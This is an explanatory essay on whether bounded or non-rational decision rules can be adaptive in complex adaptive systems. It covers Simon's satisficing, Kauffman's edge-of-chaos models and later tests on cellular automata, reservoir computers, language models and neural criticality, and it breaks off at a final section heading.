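# Can bounded or non-rational decision rules be adaptive in complex adaptive systems?

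## What are bounded and non-rational decision rules, and what would make them adaptive?

A decision rule is a procedure that turns what an agent knows into an action. A shopper who always buys the second-cheapest bottle of wine follows one, and so does a bacterium that swims straight while the sugar concentration around it rises and changes direction when the concentration falls. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists usually measure such rules against perfect rationality, which means always choosing the action with the highest expected utility given the evidence, with no limit on computation. Bounded rationality is deciding with limited information, time and computing power. A non-rational rule does not aim at perfect rationality or does not meet it, for instance because it relies on chance, biased beliefs or contradictory preferences.

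Some complexity scientists hold that complex adaptive systems, in which many agents respond to one another and change their rules with experience or selection, do better in the long run when the agents decide imperfectly. Some of them connect this with the "edge of chaos", the boundary between dynamics in which disturbances die out and dynamics in which they spread through the system. The view can mean that simple rules sometimes beat attempts to optimise, that randomness or diversity helps a group, or, most boldly, that irrationality itself is useful. People often treat these claims as one, although a result that supports one may be irrelevant to the others.

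### Expected utility and consistency

A utility is a number that represents how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* gives the example of a bet with an even chance of losing €10 or winning €20. If utility is measured in euros, the bet has an expected utility of ½ × (−10) + ½ × 20 = 5. A bet with the same stakes but a two-thirds chance of losing has an expected utility of ⅔ × (−10) + ⅓ × 20 = 0, so a perfectly rational agent prefers the even bet.

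That agent would also turn down a sure €4 in favour of the even bet, since 5 is more than 4. Someone who dreads losses might take the €4 instead. If losing €10 has a utility of −20 for her, the even bet has an expected utility of ½ × (−20) + ½ × 20 = 0, so taking the €4 is rational. Perfectly rational people can therefore choose differently because their tastes differ. They can also be unlucky, and someone who rationally takes the even bet has still chosen correctly if she loses.

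In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that utility numbers can be derived from an agent's preferences over gambles, so that its choices fit the expected-utility formula, if those preferences meet a few conditions. The agent must be able to rank any two gambles, and the ranking must be transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. If B ranks between A and C, some lottery between A and C must be exactly as good as B. Mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, must not reverse their order. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities to meet these conditions. According to *Evolutionarily stable preferences*, economists treat utility maximisation as a mathematical tool and do not take it literally.

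Transitivity matters later, as does independence from irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the preference between two options not depend on whether an inferior third option is available. This follows if each option has a fixed number, because adding a third option cannot change which of the first two numbers is larger.

### Simon's alternative

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon argued that there was no evidence that people facing choices of any complexity perform, or could perform, the computations that classical models of rational choice require. He proposed a less demanding procedure, which he called satisficing, in which a person looks through the options and takes the first one that meets a preset "aspiration level".

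His example is a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. Offers arrive one after another, and the seller must accept or refuse each before seeing the next. A satisficer takes the first offer that meets the acceptable price. That price can rise when acceptable offers are easy to find and fall when they are hard to find.

Simon also worked out how a seller with perfect powers of calculation would set her minimum price. Each day, it would equal the price she could expect if the house did not sell that day and she set all later minimums optimally. Suppose she receives one offer a day, either $12,000 or $18,000 with equal chance, and must sell by Wednesday. On Wednesday she accepts any offer, so she can expect $15,000 on average. On Tuesday she should therefore refuse anything below $15,000. If the house is still unsold on Tuesday morning, her expected price is ½ × 18,000 + ½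 × 15,000 = $16,500, so that is her minimum for Monday. The calculation is easy only because the odds of every future offer are given, and a real seller almost never knows them.

The difficulty in chess is the amount of computation, not unknown odds, because both players can see the whole position. Simon estimated that from two middle-game positions, the next sixteen moves, eight by each side, could be played in about 10<sup>24</sup> legal ways. By searching for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play. His rough trial covered only those two positions, which he analysed himself, and it measured how much searching he avoided, not the quality of the moves.

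Many economists have since tried to fit satisficing back into the classical theory by treating it as optimisation that takes into account the time and effort of thinking. Simon had anticipated this and argued that an agent generally doesn't know how much time and effort further search would take or how much it would gain, so it cannot optimise over those quantities either. Computer scientists have a related idea, bounded optimality, which applies optimisation to the agent's design instead of its individual decisions. A boundedly optimal agent runs the program that performs best among those its hardware can run.

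### Four ways to fall short

Simon had in mind limits on information and computation. Ignorance alone does not violate perfect rationality as defined above, because that definition requires only the best choice given the evidence. An ill-informed agent does fall short of the textbook "economic man", who has complete information and perfect foresight. An agent with limited computation falls short of both standards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces an example from the statistician Leonard Savage, in which a person who must bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate that digit to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize.

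An agent may also act partly by chance. When there is no opponent, tossing a coin between two actions can never have a higher expected utility than the better action, because its expected utility is the average of theirs. Against an opponent, however, randomising can help. In matching pennies, two players each show a coin, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Each player can exploit any pattern in the other's choices, so the only safe strategy is to choose heads or tails at random with equal probability. Randomising can therefore be fully rational, and random behaviour in a population does not prove that its members are irrational. Random actions can also help an agent learn. In reinforcement learning, a program learns from rewards, and it takes random actions to find out what untried ones bring. *(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023)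 lists these random actions among seemingly irrational but useful behaviours.

Biased beliefs are a separate failing, since an agent can maximise perfectly using the wrong probabilities. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people about a hit-and-run accident in a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness who is right 80% of the time says the cab was Blue. Across many such accidents, the witness would correctly call a Blue cab Blue in 0.15 × 0.80 = 12% of cases and wrongly call a Green cab Blue in 0.85 × 0.20 = 17%, so the chance that the cab was Blue is 12/29, or about 41%. The most common answer was 80%. Critics reply that the correct answer depends on a theory of witness testimony, which the puzzle doesn't specify. This difficulty recurs because one has to be sure of the right belief before calling another one biased.

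The roundworm *C. elegans* shows the remaining case, inconsistent preferences. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* reports that worms preferred one odour to another by about two to one when the third option was a plain buffer solution. When a third odour replaced the buffer, the worms preferred the second odour to the first by about two to one, although only about 10% of them chose the third. No fixed values for the odours could produce this reversal.

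Choices can look inconsistent without being irrational, however, if the chooser's state changes between them. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) gives the example of a diner who prefers lamb to ice cream before dinner, ice cream to coffee straight after it, and coffee to lamb a few minutes later, because her appetite has changed. The paper reports the same effect in starlings. The birds chose between a larger portion of food and a shorter wait, after training that also included one of two inferior "decoy" options. Their preference seemed to depend on which decoy they had met. But one decoy also left them better fed than the other, and when the researchers evened out the intake with extra food, they could no longer detect a difference. Each group had only six birds, and the decoy effect itself was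 borderline (p = 0.06). A companion test without decoys is more persuasive, because a difference in feeding alone was enough to shift the preference.

### Two roads and eighteen commuters

The agents so far have mostly chosen alone, but in a complex adaptive system the value of a choice depends on what everyone else does, as in commuting. In *Commuters route choice behaviour*, Selten, Chmura and colleagues (2007) had laboratory groups of 18 people each choose between a main road and a side road 200 times. Travel took 6 + 2*n* units of time on the main road and 12 + 3*n* on the side road, where *n* is the number of drivers on that road. Each driver earned 40 points minus the travel time.

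If 12 drivers take the main road and 6 take the side road, both roads take 30 units and every driver earns 10 points. A driver who switched to the side road would need 33 units, and one who switched to the main road would need 32. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. The group would earn 181 points instead of 180 with 11 drivers on the main road and 7 on the side road, but each side-road driver would then need 33 units and could cut that to 30 by switching to the main road.

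A perfectly rational commuter still can't work out which road to take. In equilibrium, 6 of the 18 commuters take the side road, but they could be any 6, so there are 18,564 different equilibria. Road networks of this kind generally have at least one equilibrium and often a great many. *Route vs. Segment* repeats Kahneman's remark, made about a simpler game, that it looks like "magic" when independent players come near an equilibrium.

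One solution is for every driver to choose a road at random. If each of the other 17 drivers takes the main road with probability *x*, a commuter's expected travel time is 8 + 34*x* on the main road and 66 − 51*x* on the side road. The two are equal when *x* = 58/85, about 0.68. No driver can then do better than to randomise in the same way, so this too is a Nash equilibrium. It is a poor one, because drivers who choose independently often crowd one road or the other by chance, which raises the expected trip from 30 units to 31.2.

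The average number of commuters on the side road was almost exactly 6, as the 12–6 split predicts, but the number kept fluctuating until the end of all twelve sessions. People also weren't choosing at random with fixed probabilities, which would have produced 72% more road changes. About 44% tended to change roads after a bad trip, while another 14% tended to change after a good one, apparently because they expected a crowd to follow. Selten and colleagues reproduced the main results with simulated drivers who chose among four crude rules (take the main road, take the side road, or react in one of these two ways) and used a rule more often the higher its past payoffs. This setup has all the parts of a complex adaptive system on a small scale, since each driver's traffic consists of the other drivers and everyone's rules shift with experience.

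### When rational choices leave everyone worse off

On the two roads, the group loses one point in 181 at equilibrium, but such losses can be far larger. In the prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. If both stay silent, each gets one year in prison. If both confess, each gets five. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other gets ten. Whatever the other does, a suspect shortens his own sentence by confessing, from one year to none or from ten to five. Two perfectly rational suspects who care only about their own sentences therefore both confess, which is the only Nash equilibrium, and each serves five years instead of the one year he would have served if both had stayed silent.

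In the prisoner's dilemma, two suspects who stay silent out of blind habit do better than two who each reason their way to confessing. This advantage is not enough to show that the habit is adaptive, and many arguments about useful irrationality go wrong by overlooking this.

### What "adaptive" has to specify

A rule is adaptive if it raises survival, growth or performance over time, which is a different test from consistency. In *Mate choice in fruit flies is rational and adaptive*, Arbuthnott, Fedina and colleagues (2017) found that male flies' choices met both tests, since the males ranked females transitively and their choices brought them more offspring. But natural selection does not work by principles of coherence, as *Factors Modulating the Occurrence of the Selective-Value Effect in Tufted Capuchin Monkeys* points out, and a choice that breaks economists' axioms may still improve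 an animal's fitness. That study leaves to later research whether the monkeys' own biases improve theirs.

Whether a rule is adaptive depends on whose outcomes are considered. Habitual silence is good for two suspects who share the habit, but disastrous for a silent suspect whose partner confesses. In the road example, shifting one driver from the equilibrium to reach the 11–7 split raises the group's total, but the seven drivers on the side road then earn 7 points each instead of 10.

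A claim that a rule is adaptive must also specify a measure of success and a period of time. In the early 1980s the political scientist Robert Axelrod held a tournament for strategies that play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. Tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move, won on total points across many matches. Against an opponent who never cooperates, it loses the first round and ties the rest, so it finishes behind in that match. If the game lasted only one round, no strategy could beat unconditional defection.

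Finally, calling a rule adaptive requires naming the rival it is compared with. The seller who holds out for $15,000 will on average get more than one who takes the first offer, and no more than one who knows the odds of every future offer and calculates. How she compares with a seller who calculates from bad guesses depends on the guesses. Simon recognized that ranking two procedures usually requires a broader criterion that covers both. The choice of rival also matters in judging tit-for-tat. It beat the other entries in Axelrod's tournament, but a perfectly rational player who knew that the opponent would play tit-for-tat no matter what would also adopt tit-for-tat, or something very close to it.

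## Why did complexity scientists link imperfect decision-makers to the edge of chaos?

Axelrod's tournament compared decision rules by their scores, but complexity scientists came to imperfect decision-makers by studying networks whose parts don't decide anything. The biologist Stuart Kauffman argued in *The Sciences of Complexity and "Origins of Order"*, a 1990 lecture to philosophers of science, that the laws governing "boundedly rational, optimally complex biological and social actors" are central to a new science of complexity. He counted both the bacterium *E. coli* and IBM among these actors, and he began his case for them with genes.

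### Networks of switches

Genes can turn one another on and off. As a medical student in the 1960s, Kauffman wondered whether natural selection had to fine-tune this circuitry to produce an orderly embryo, or whether a randomly wired circuit would be orderly anyway. His model, the random Boolean network, has *N* elements, each either on or off. Every element receives inputs from *K* others chosen at random, and a randomly chosen rule determines whether it will be on or off after each combination of inputs. The wiring and rules stay fixed while all the elements update together at each step.

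*Order for Free* (Kauffman, 1996) describes the elements as 10,000 light bulbs with two inputs each. One bulb might turn on only if both its inputs were on a moment before, and another only if both were off. The network has 2<sup>10,000</sup> possible states. Because the number is finite and each state leads to exactly one next state, the network must eventually return to a state it has already visited and then repeat the same cycle. In Kauffman's simulations, cycle length grew roughly as the square root of the number of elements, which for 10,000 bulbs means about 100 states, far fewer than most people would expect.

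To test whether a network is ordered or chaotic, one can run two identical copies, flip one bulb in one copy and count how many bulbs differ at the next step. The network has *N* × *K* connections, so each bulb feeds *K* others on average. Each of those now responds to a different combination of inputs. If *p* is the chance that a rule assigns "on" to any combination, the probability that one of the old and new responses is on and the other off is 2*p*(1 − *p*). One flipped bulb therefore changes about 2*Kp*(1 − *p*) bulbs at the next step.

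When *p* is 0.5, this factor is *K*/2. With one input per bulb, a disturbance halves at each step and dies out. With four inputs, it doubles, so a single flip would change about 1,000 bulbs after ten steps in a network large enough for the effects not to overlap. With two inputs, the factor is 1, which puts the network on the boundary. Bias in the rules can restore order to a densely connected network. If *K* is 4 and *p* is 0.9, the factor falls to 0.72 because most bulbs stay on whatever their inputs do. The boundary for *K* = 4 lies at *p* ≈ 0.85 or 0.15.

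The physicists Bernard Derrida and Yves Pomeau derived the transition mathematically in 1986, for a simplified network whose wiring changes at random at every step. Kauffman's lecture still described two-input networks as ordered. In *Candidate Laws for the Coconstruction of a Biosphere*, a chapter of his book *Investigations*, he later credited Derrida and Pomeau with locating the boundary.

In an ordered network, most bulbs freeze on or off and form one connected region, with small islands of blinking bulbs inside it. A disturbance in one island can't cross the frozen region to reach another. In a chaotic network, the blinking region spans the whole system. At the boundary between order and chaos, the blinking region is just breaking up into islands, and disturbances set off avalanches of change of all sizes, many small and a few enormous.

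The computer scientist Christopher Langton found a similar transition in cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that all follow the same rule and respond only to their neighbours. He varied lambda, the share of entries in the rule that make a cell active. For on/off cells, lambda plays the same role as *p*. Langton also measured mutual information, or how much knowing one cell's state reduces uncertainty about another's next state. It equals *H*(*A*) + *H*(*B*) − *H*(*A*,*B*), where *H* is uncertainty in bits. A cell that is on half the time has one bit of uncertainty. If two such cells always match, their joint uncertainty is also one bit, so their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If they are unrelated, their joint uncertainty is two bits, so their mutual information is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. It is also zero if both cells are frozen, because every term is zero.

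According to Kauffman, Langton found that mutual information peaked at the transition between order and chaos. A system needs correlations between distant parts to do complicated computations, but it can have them without computing anything useful.

### Why the boundary should favour adaptation

Kauffman expected to find adaptive systems near the boundary between order and chaos mainly because of how small changes affect them. Evolution works by accumulating minor improvements. Randomly swapping the instructions in an ordinary computer program almost always ruins it, and Kauffman argued that chaotic networks are similarly fragile. Deep in the ordered regime, small changes do so little that a system adapts too slowly to keep up when its environment shifts. Near the boundary, most changes have small effects and a few have large ones.

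He argued similarly that a system can coordinate as a whole only if a signal from one part can reach distant parts. In a frozen network, a signal reaches only a few neighbours, while in a chaotic one, every signal sets off changes almost everywhere, and these changes interfere with one another.

In *Candidate Laws*, Kauffman added an argument about perception. When two states of a network lead to the same next state, the network has in effect classified them as equivalent, as a cell does when it responds identically to two slightly different sugar concentrations. Too much convergence would erase distinctions that matter to the cell, and divergence would make it respond differently to every bit of noise. Kauffman therefore proposed that cells can make the most reliable distinctions slightly on the ordered side of the boundary between order and chaos.

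Some biological evidence suggests that cells are on the ordered side of the boundary between order and chaos. Kauffman and several colleagues collected published rules for genes in yeast, fruit flies, maize, mice and other organisms. Rules in which a single input could determine the outcome were far more common than chance would predict, and model networks with the same bias were ordered. Kauffman acknowledged that genes with such rules may be easier to detect and study. The finding also doesn't show whether cells would do worse elsewhere. Kauffman described a numerical test, then under way, of whether cells make the most reliable distinctions at the boundary, but wrote, "I do not know the answers".

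The best position for a single cell also depends on its neighbours. A cell exactly at the boundary between order and chaos would tip into chaos once chemical signals from other cells added to its inputs. Kauffman suggested that each cell therefore stays well inside the ordered regime while the community as a whole sits at the boundary. On this view, what is best for the system isn't necessarily best for each of its members.

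Kauffman also reported in his lecture simulations in which networks played games against one another and evolved by mutation and selection. The networks moved to the boundary between order and chaos, which he took as evidence that selection favours it. Other researchers later tested the wider claim, with mixed results.

### Landscapes that shift

Kauffman used fitness landscapes to study agents that, unlike genes and light bulbs, have goals. A fitness landscape assigns a performance value to every possible configuration of a system. When frogs evolve sticky tongues, they change the landscape of the flies they hunt, because a slippery body may now help a fly more than fast wings. Companies also change one another's landscapes, as carmakers changed the landscape of blacksmiths.

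Kauffman and Sonke Johnsen turned this idea into a model in 1991. Each agent has *N* traits, and its fitness is the average of the traits' contributions, which are random numbers between 0 and 1. Each contribution depends on the trait itself and on *K* of the agent's other traits, so *K* measures how much an agent's traits interfere with one another. This *K* is different from the number of inputs to a light bulb.

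If *K* is zero, an agent can reach the single best configuration by improving one trait at a time. Suppose an agent has ten traits and each affects all the others, so that *K* is 9. Changing any trait then produces an entirely new set of contributions. Each configuration has ten neighbours that differ from it in one trait, and a 1 in 11 chance of being better than all of them. About 93 of the 1,024 configurations are therefore local peaks, where changing any one trait makes the agent worse off. An agent that makes one improvement at a time will usually get stuck on a mediocre peak.

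The model then links the landscapes by making each trait's contribution also depend on *C* traits in each of the agent's partners. With three partners and *C* = 2, six of an agent's ten contributions may change after each partner alters a single trait, so the agent's old peak may no longer be a peak.

The agents take turns trying changes and keep those that raise their own fitness, given their partners' current traits. If *K* is high relative to *C* times the number of partners, they soon reach a limited kind of Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing a single trait. If *K* is relatively low, the landscapes shift faster than the agents can climb them. According to a grant abstract archived by Grantome, this chaotic regime is called the "Arms Race" in evolutionary biology.

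Kauffman and Johnsen found that average fitness was highest between the ordered and chaotic regimes, where equilibria only just form. Agents in the ordered regime settle quickly on poor compromises among their own conflicting traits, while those in the chaotic regime rarely keep a good position for long.

Agents might also reach the edge of chaos without anyone steering them. Kauffman described versions of the model in which agents can alter the ruggedness of their own landscapes and their sensitivity to others, and the whole system moves there. He called this surprising result important "if general". In *Investigations*, a set of 1996 lectures, he set out to show that agents can bring it about while each pursues only its own fitness.

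These simulations are the strongest part of the case, but they don't vary how well the agents reason. Every agent tries a change and keeps it if it helps immediately. This short-sighted rule is boundedly rational, and it is the same in the ordered regime, in the chaotic regime and at the boundary. The model compares ways of connecting simple agents and includes no perfectly rational agent who could foresee how the others would respond. Kauffman's later work on "patches", in which parts of a system ignore the harm they do to other parts, comes closer to testing an imperfect rule.

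### From the system to the agent

To reach a conclusion about decision-makers, the argument needs further premises. Its full form is roughly this:

1. Networks of many interacting elements have an ordered regime, a chaotic regime and a boundary between them. Derrida and Pomeau proved this for simplified Boolean networks, and simulations agree.
2. Systems adapt best at the boundary or slightly on its ordered side. Kauffman and Johnsen's simulations support this for one family of models. As a general claim it is conjecture.
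3. Agents that adapt for their own benefit bring the system to the boundary. Kauffman reported this as a simulation result, and its extension to real ecosystems and economies is conjecture.
4. The further ahead agents calculate, or the more elaborately they model one another, the more sensitive the system becomes to small differences in what they do. This is conjecture.
5. Agents with an intermediate amount of reasoning therefore do better than both simpler agents and perfectly rational ones. This is conjecture too, and it requires that whatever is best for the system also be best for the agent.

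Only the claim about calculation and modelling is specific to rationality. Kauffman defended it with a thought experiment about the economy. He complained that economists had no good reason ever to stop turning up the "smart knob". They usually explained bounded rationality by the resources that computation requires, as in the attempts to absorb Simon's satisficing into the classical theory. Kauffman called that answer trivial and proposed that too much calculation does harm even when it requires no resources.

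Kauffman imagined a planner who decides what an economy should produce now by calculating a number of periods ahead. If the list of possible goods never changes, the best plan for the present changes at first as the planner looks further ahead, then settles. If inventions keep adding goods, Kauffman expected the plan to settle at first and then vary more and more widely. For example, looking 207 periods ahead, the planner discovers a future product that makes one of today's goods indispensable. Looking 208 periods ahead, he discovers a substitute that removes the reason for making today's good.

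This variation does little harm to a single planner. Kauffman conceded that one who picked any distant horizon, say 1,000 periods, would allocate resources very well. But when many producers who cannot talk to one another make the same calculation with slightly different horizons, their plans can conflict. One looks 207 periods ahead and starts making a good, while the firm that should supply its parts looks 208 periods ahead and makes something else. At a nearer horizon, perhaps seven periods, the plan changes least from one horizon to the next, so small differences in horizon cause the least disruption and supply comes closest to meeting demand.

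The thought experiment supports coordinating on a short planning horizon, which is a weaker claim than that agents should be less intelligent. Producers' plans would also fit together if everyone looked exactly 1,000 periods ahead. The short horizon is better only because it tolerates small mismatches. A perfectly rational producer who expected everyone else to plan seven periods ahead would have good reason to do the same, even if she could calculate much further. Kauffman also told his audience that the work was just beginning and that the conclusions he suspected went beyond what mathematics or simulation had shown.

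He drew a more general conclusion at the end of the lecture. An agent carries a simplified picture of its world, which includes other agents because they make up much of that world. He reasoned that if calculating too far ahead does harm, there is no point in a picture more complex than the world requires. In *Order for Free* he said more bluntly that a system evolves badly if its agents are "either too intelligent or too stupid". He didn't say how to measure the right amount of intelligence.

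Darley and Kauffman, in *Natural Rationality* (1996), modelled agents that predict one another. Each agent searches for a good model of its environment, and outcomes depend on agents' predictions about their neighbours. The system can swing between states of low and high complexity. These cycles are a reason to doubt that agents will always converge on one shared and correct set of expectations. But they don't establish that an agent with a moderately complex model earns more than one with a better model, and the argument for bounded rationality depends on that claim.

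### Drivers who guess about other drivers

David Batten's *Discovering Artificial Economics* (2000) applies the same reasoning to traffic. It begins with simulations in which cars follow simple rules on a road divided into cells. In light traffic, travel times are predictable to within about 3%. The error can rise to 65% or more near the density at which the road carries the most cars, so traffic is least predictable close to its most efficient density. One car that gets too close to the car in front can start a jam that spreads backwards through the traffic.

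The cars in these simulations have no beliefs about one another. Their density brings them to the boundary, and the drivers' intelligence does not affect the result. Batten recognised this and treated drivers' learning as a separate source of fluctuations.

Batten imagines commuters in the same position as the eighteen participants in Selten and colleagues' experiment, who could not work out the best road because it depended on everyone else's choice. Each driver keeps several hunches in mind and acts on the one that has worked best so far. A driver might believe that tomorrow's trip will take as long as yesterday's, that it will resemble the trip two weeks ago, or that leaving half an hour later would save time. Using Anthony Downs's terms, Batten calls drivers "sheep" if they keep a hunch until it has failed many times and "explorers" if they switch readily. He cites a survey of 4,000 drivers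 in which about a quarter would not change their commute whatever traffic information they received.

Explorers try to improve their forecasts by building more complex models of the traffic. According to Batten, these models are also more sensitive to small changes in what other drivers do. As explorers adopt them, beliefs shift faster and traffic becomes harder to predict. Eventually an explorer realises that she has too little data to support a complex model and returns to a simpler one. Her behaviour then becomes steadier, because the simpler model is less sensitive to what other drivers do. Batten expected most drivers' beliefs to hover between these two extremes, near the edge of chaos.

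This is a plausible explanation of why models of other people should be neither too simple nor too complex, but Batten supported it with verbal reasoning and no simulation. Traffic that keeps fluctuating is weak evidence for it, because Selten's commuters also kept changing their choices, and crude rules with no models of other drivers reproduced the main results of that experiment.

Batten's practical advice also complicates the idea that the boundary is the best place to be. He warned that traffic guidance systems may push roads closer to it, so that they carry more cars but travel times become more erratic. He also suggested making some drivers wait before entering a road, to keep its density just below the point of maximum flow. The road would carry slightly fewer cars, but journeys would be more reliable, which is better for a commuter who has to arrive on time.

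## Do adaptive systems really work best at the edge of chaos?

Kauffman expected adaptive systems in general, not just gene networks, to work best near the boundary between order and chaos and to evolve towards it. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tested these expectations on cellular automata, neural networks, language models and schools of fish. Some systems perform best at the boundary, but others do better far from it.

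### Evolving a rule that can count

The physicist Norman Packard published an influential early test in 1988. He evolved cellular automata for a particular task using a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly discards the worst members of a population and replaces them with altered copies of the rest. Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield described his experiment and tried to reproduce it in *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (1993).

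Each automaton was a row of cells in state 0 or 1. A cell's next state depended on its own state and those of the three cells on each side. Seven cells can form 128 patterns, so a rule is a list of 128 outputs, and Langton's lambda is the share of them that are 1. The task was to determine whether more than half of the cells started as 1s. If so, all the cells should end as 1s, and if not, as 0s. An ordinary computer can count the 1s, but each cell's update uses only seven cells, while the correct result depends on the whole row.

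Packard started with rules spread evenly across all values of lambda. After 100 generations, the rules had clustered around 0.24 and 0.83. He had also measured how fast small disturbances spread under randomly chosen rules, which put the boundaries between order and chaos at roughly 0.25 and 0.80. He concluded that when a task requires complex computation, evolution tends to select rules near the boundary.

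Mitchell and colleagues evolved populations of 100 rules on rows of 149 cells. In each generation they scored every rule on 300 random starting rows, kept the best 50 and replaced the rest with recombined and mutated rules. By the end of 30 runs of 100 generations each, the rules had clustered around 0.43 and 0.57, and none was near either of Packard's values.

The task's symmetry is a mathematical reason to expect good rules to have a lambda near 0.5. Swapping all the 0s and 1s in a row also swaps the correct answer. A rule with a lambda of 0.24 turns about 97 of the 128 patterns into 0, so it will remove 1s from some rows in which 1s are the majority. If the 1s fall below half, a rule that otherwise works will then fill the row with 0s, which is the wrong answer. Rules with a high lambda make the opposite mistake.

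The best rule Mitchell and colleagues knew of has a lambda of exactly 0.5. Péter Gács and two co-authors had designed it for another purpose. Under this rule, a cell in state 0 adopts the majority state among itself, its left neighbour and the cell three places to the left. A cell in state 1 does the same with the corresponding cells to its right. The rule scored about 0.98 out of 1, while the best evolved rule scored 0.95.

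The evolved rules ended up with lambda values on either side of 0.5 because they relied on a shortcut. Those near 0.43 turned most patterns into 0 but enlarged any sufficiently long block of 1s. Long blocks of 1s are more common when 1s are the majority, so this usually gave the right answer. Rules near 0.57 did the same with 0s and 1s swapped. Chance also moved the populations towards 0.5, because far more rules have a lambda near 0.5 than near 0 or 1. When the researchers switched selection off, most rules drifted there within ten generations.

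Mitchell and colleagues did not know why Packard's result was so different from theirs. They could not obtain all his settings, although small changes to their own made no qualitative difference. His program penalised new rules that closely resembled existing ones, but adding a similar penalty did not move their clusters. They speculated that his program contained some other, unreported mechanism. Packard also did not report how well the rules in his two clusters performed, so those rules may not have been good at the task.

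The failure to reproduce Packard's result removes his evidence, but it does not show that rules near the boundary compute badly. In this kind of task, the best lambda depends on the proportion of 1s that the automaton has to detect, not on where the boundary is. Lambda is also a poor guide to how an individual rule behaves. Gács's rule has a lambda in the middle of the range where the average rule is chaotic, yet it settles into all 0s or all 1s. A fairer test would measure how close each system's own behaviour is to chaos.

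### Networks that process signals

Reservoir computers, which are networks with fixed, usually random, internal connections, allow such a test. An incoming signal drives the network, and training adjusts only how much each node's activity counts towards the output. Researchers can therefore move the network closer to instability and see how its accuracy changes. In 2004, Nils Bertschinger and Thomas Natschläger reported that randomly connected networks of simple on/off units could perform complex computations on a changing signal only near the boundary between order and chaos.

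Carroll (2020), in *Do Reservoir Computers Work Best at the Edge of Chaos?*, noted that many simulations had confirmed that they do, but often with the same type of node. He tried other types in networks of 100 nodes. Many of these never become chaotic. Instead, their activity grows without limit past a certain point, so he preferred the term "edge of stability".

One of Carroll's tasks used the Lorenz system, three equations whose solutions are chaotic. The network received one of the three variables and had to reconstruct another. Carroll searched through random settings and found a network whose error was lowest just before it became unstable. He also found one, built from the same equations with different constants, whose error rose as it approached instability.

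Activity in a reservoir becomes more varied near the edge, which should help with difficult computations. But the activity must also follow the input consistently, so that similar states of the Lorenz system produce similar states of the network. In the network that got worse, this correspondence broke down near the edge because the network's own dynamics added variation that the input did not contain. Carroll found that another type of network had a different problem. It followed its input consistently but produced signals whose frequencies matched the target poorly.

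Carroll deliberately looked for counterexamples, so his results show that the rule has exceptions but not how common they are. His earlier simulations, in *Mutual Information and the Edge of Chaos in Reservoir Computers* (2019), also produced both excellent and poor performance at the boundary, depending on the settings. A recent tutorial, *Reservoir as a Dynamical System* (2026), accepts his conclusion that the rule is not universal. His networks also complicate Kauffman's argument about perception, because the best compromise between varied internal states and a reliable response to the input need not be near the boundary.

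### Language models trained on cellular automata

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, asked whether a system learns more from data produced near the boundary. They trained separate copies of GPT-2, an early language model, each to predict what came next in the patterns of a different cellular automaton. Each cell in these automata responds only to itself and its two immediate neighbours.

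The researchers then froze the main part of each model and retrained only its input and output layers on three new tasks. Two were puzzles in which the model had to continue a sequence of shapes that changed colour and, in the harder version, also moved and rotated. In the third, the model had to predict the next move in chess games between strong players. Because the main part stayed fixed, differences between the models should reflect what they had learned from the automata.

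Models trained on more complex patterns generally learned the puzzles faster and predicted chess moves more accurately. Training on patterns that became uniform or repetitive gave the worst results on average. Training on automata with intricate structures that were neither repetitive nor fully chaotic gave the best results on chess. Zhang and colleagues concluded that there is a "sweet spot" at high but not excessive complexity.

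They also looked for an explanation in the models' attention, a measure of how much each part of the input influences a prediction. Each row of an automaton depends only on the row before it, so a model could succeed by learning the automaton's eight-entry rule and ignoring any rows before that. Models trained on complex patterns still gave more weight to earlier rows (correlation with complexity 0.66). The researchers conjectured that this more elaborate solution is what helps with other tasks.

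The evidence that too much complexity does harm is much weaker than the evidence that too little does. The overall correlation between complexity and performance is positive, and chaotic automata as a group gave better results than repetitive ones. The decline at the chaotic end depends on a few automata, three of which Zhang and colleagues name, and they describe the sweet spot as a qualitative finding. They also cite Mitchell and colleagues' paper as evidence that rules near the edge of chaos are better at complex tasks, but that paper did not conclude this. The experiment varied the complexity of the training data and did not test whether the language models work better when their own dynamics are near the edge of chaos.

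### Brains near a critical point

Research on living systems usually refers to critical points, where the behaviour of a whole system changes qualitatively. Examples include the boundary between order and chaos and the point at which a disorganised swarm begins to move in a common direction. The "criticality hypothesis" holds that living systems that process information across many parts should operate at or near such a point, where small signals have the largest effect on the whole. The hypothesis attracted new attention after John Beggs and Dietmar Plenz reported critical avalanches of activity among neurons in 2003, according to *Phase Transitions and Criticality in the Collective Behavior of Animals* (Romanczuk and Daniels, 2022).

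In such an avalanche, one neuron makes others fire, and these set off more. The branching ratio is the average number of neurons that each one sets off. It plays the same role as the factor *K*/2 in Kauffman's light-bulb networks, so the critical point is again at 1. An avalanche involves 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 neurons on average if the ratio is 0.5, and 10 if it is 0.9.

Poel, Daniels and colleagues (2021) noted in *Subcritical escape waves in schooling fish* that the evidence for criticality came from neural tissue in the laboratory, while recordings from living brains suggested a ratio below 1. Staying below the critical point makes a brain less sensitive to faint signals, but also less likely to amplify noise. Researchers still disagree about whether healthy brains sit at the critical point or somewhat below it.

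### Fish that keep their distance

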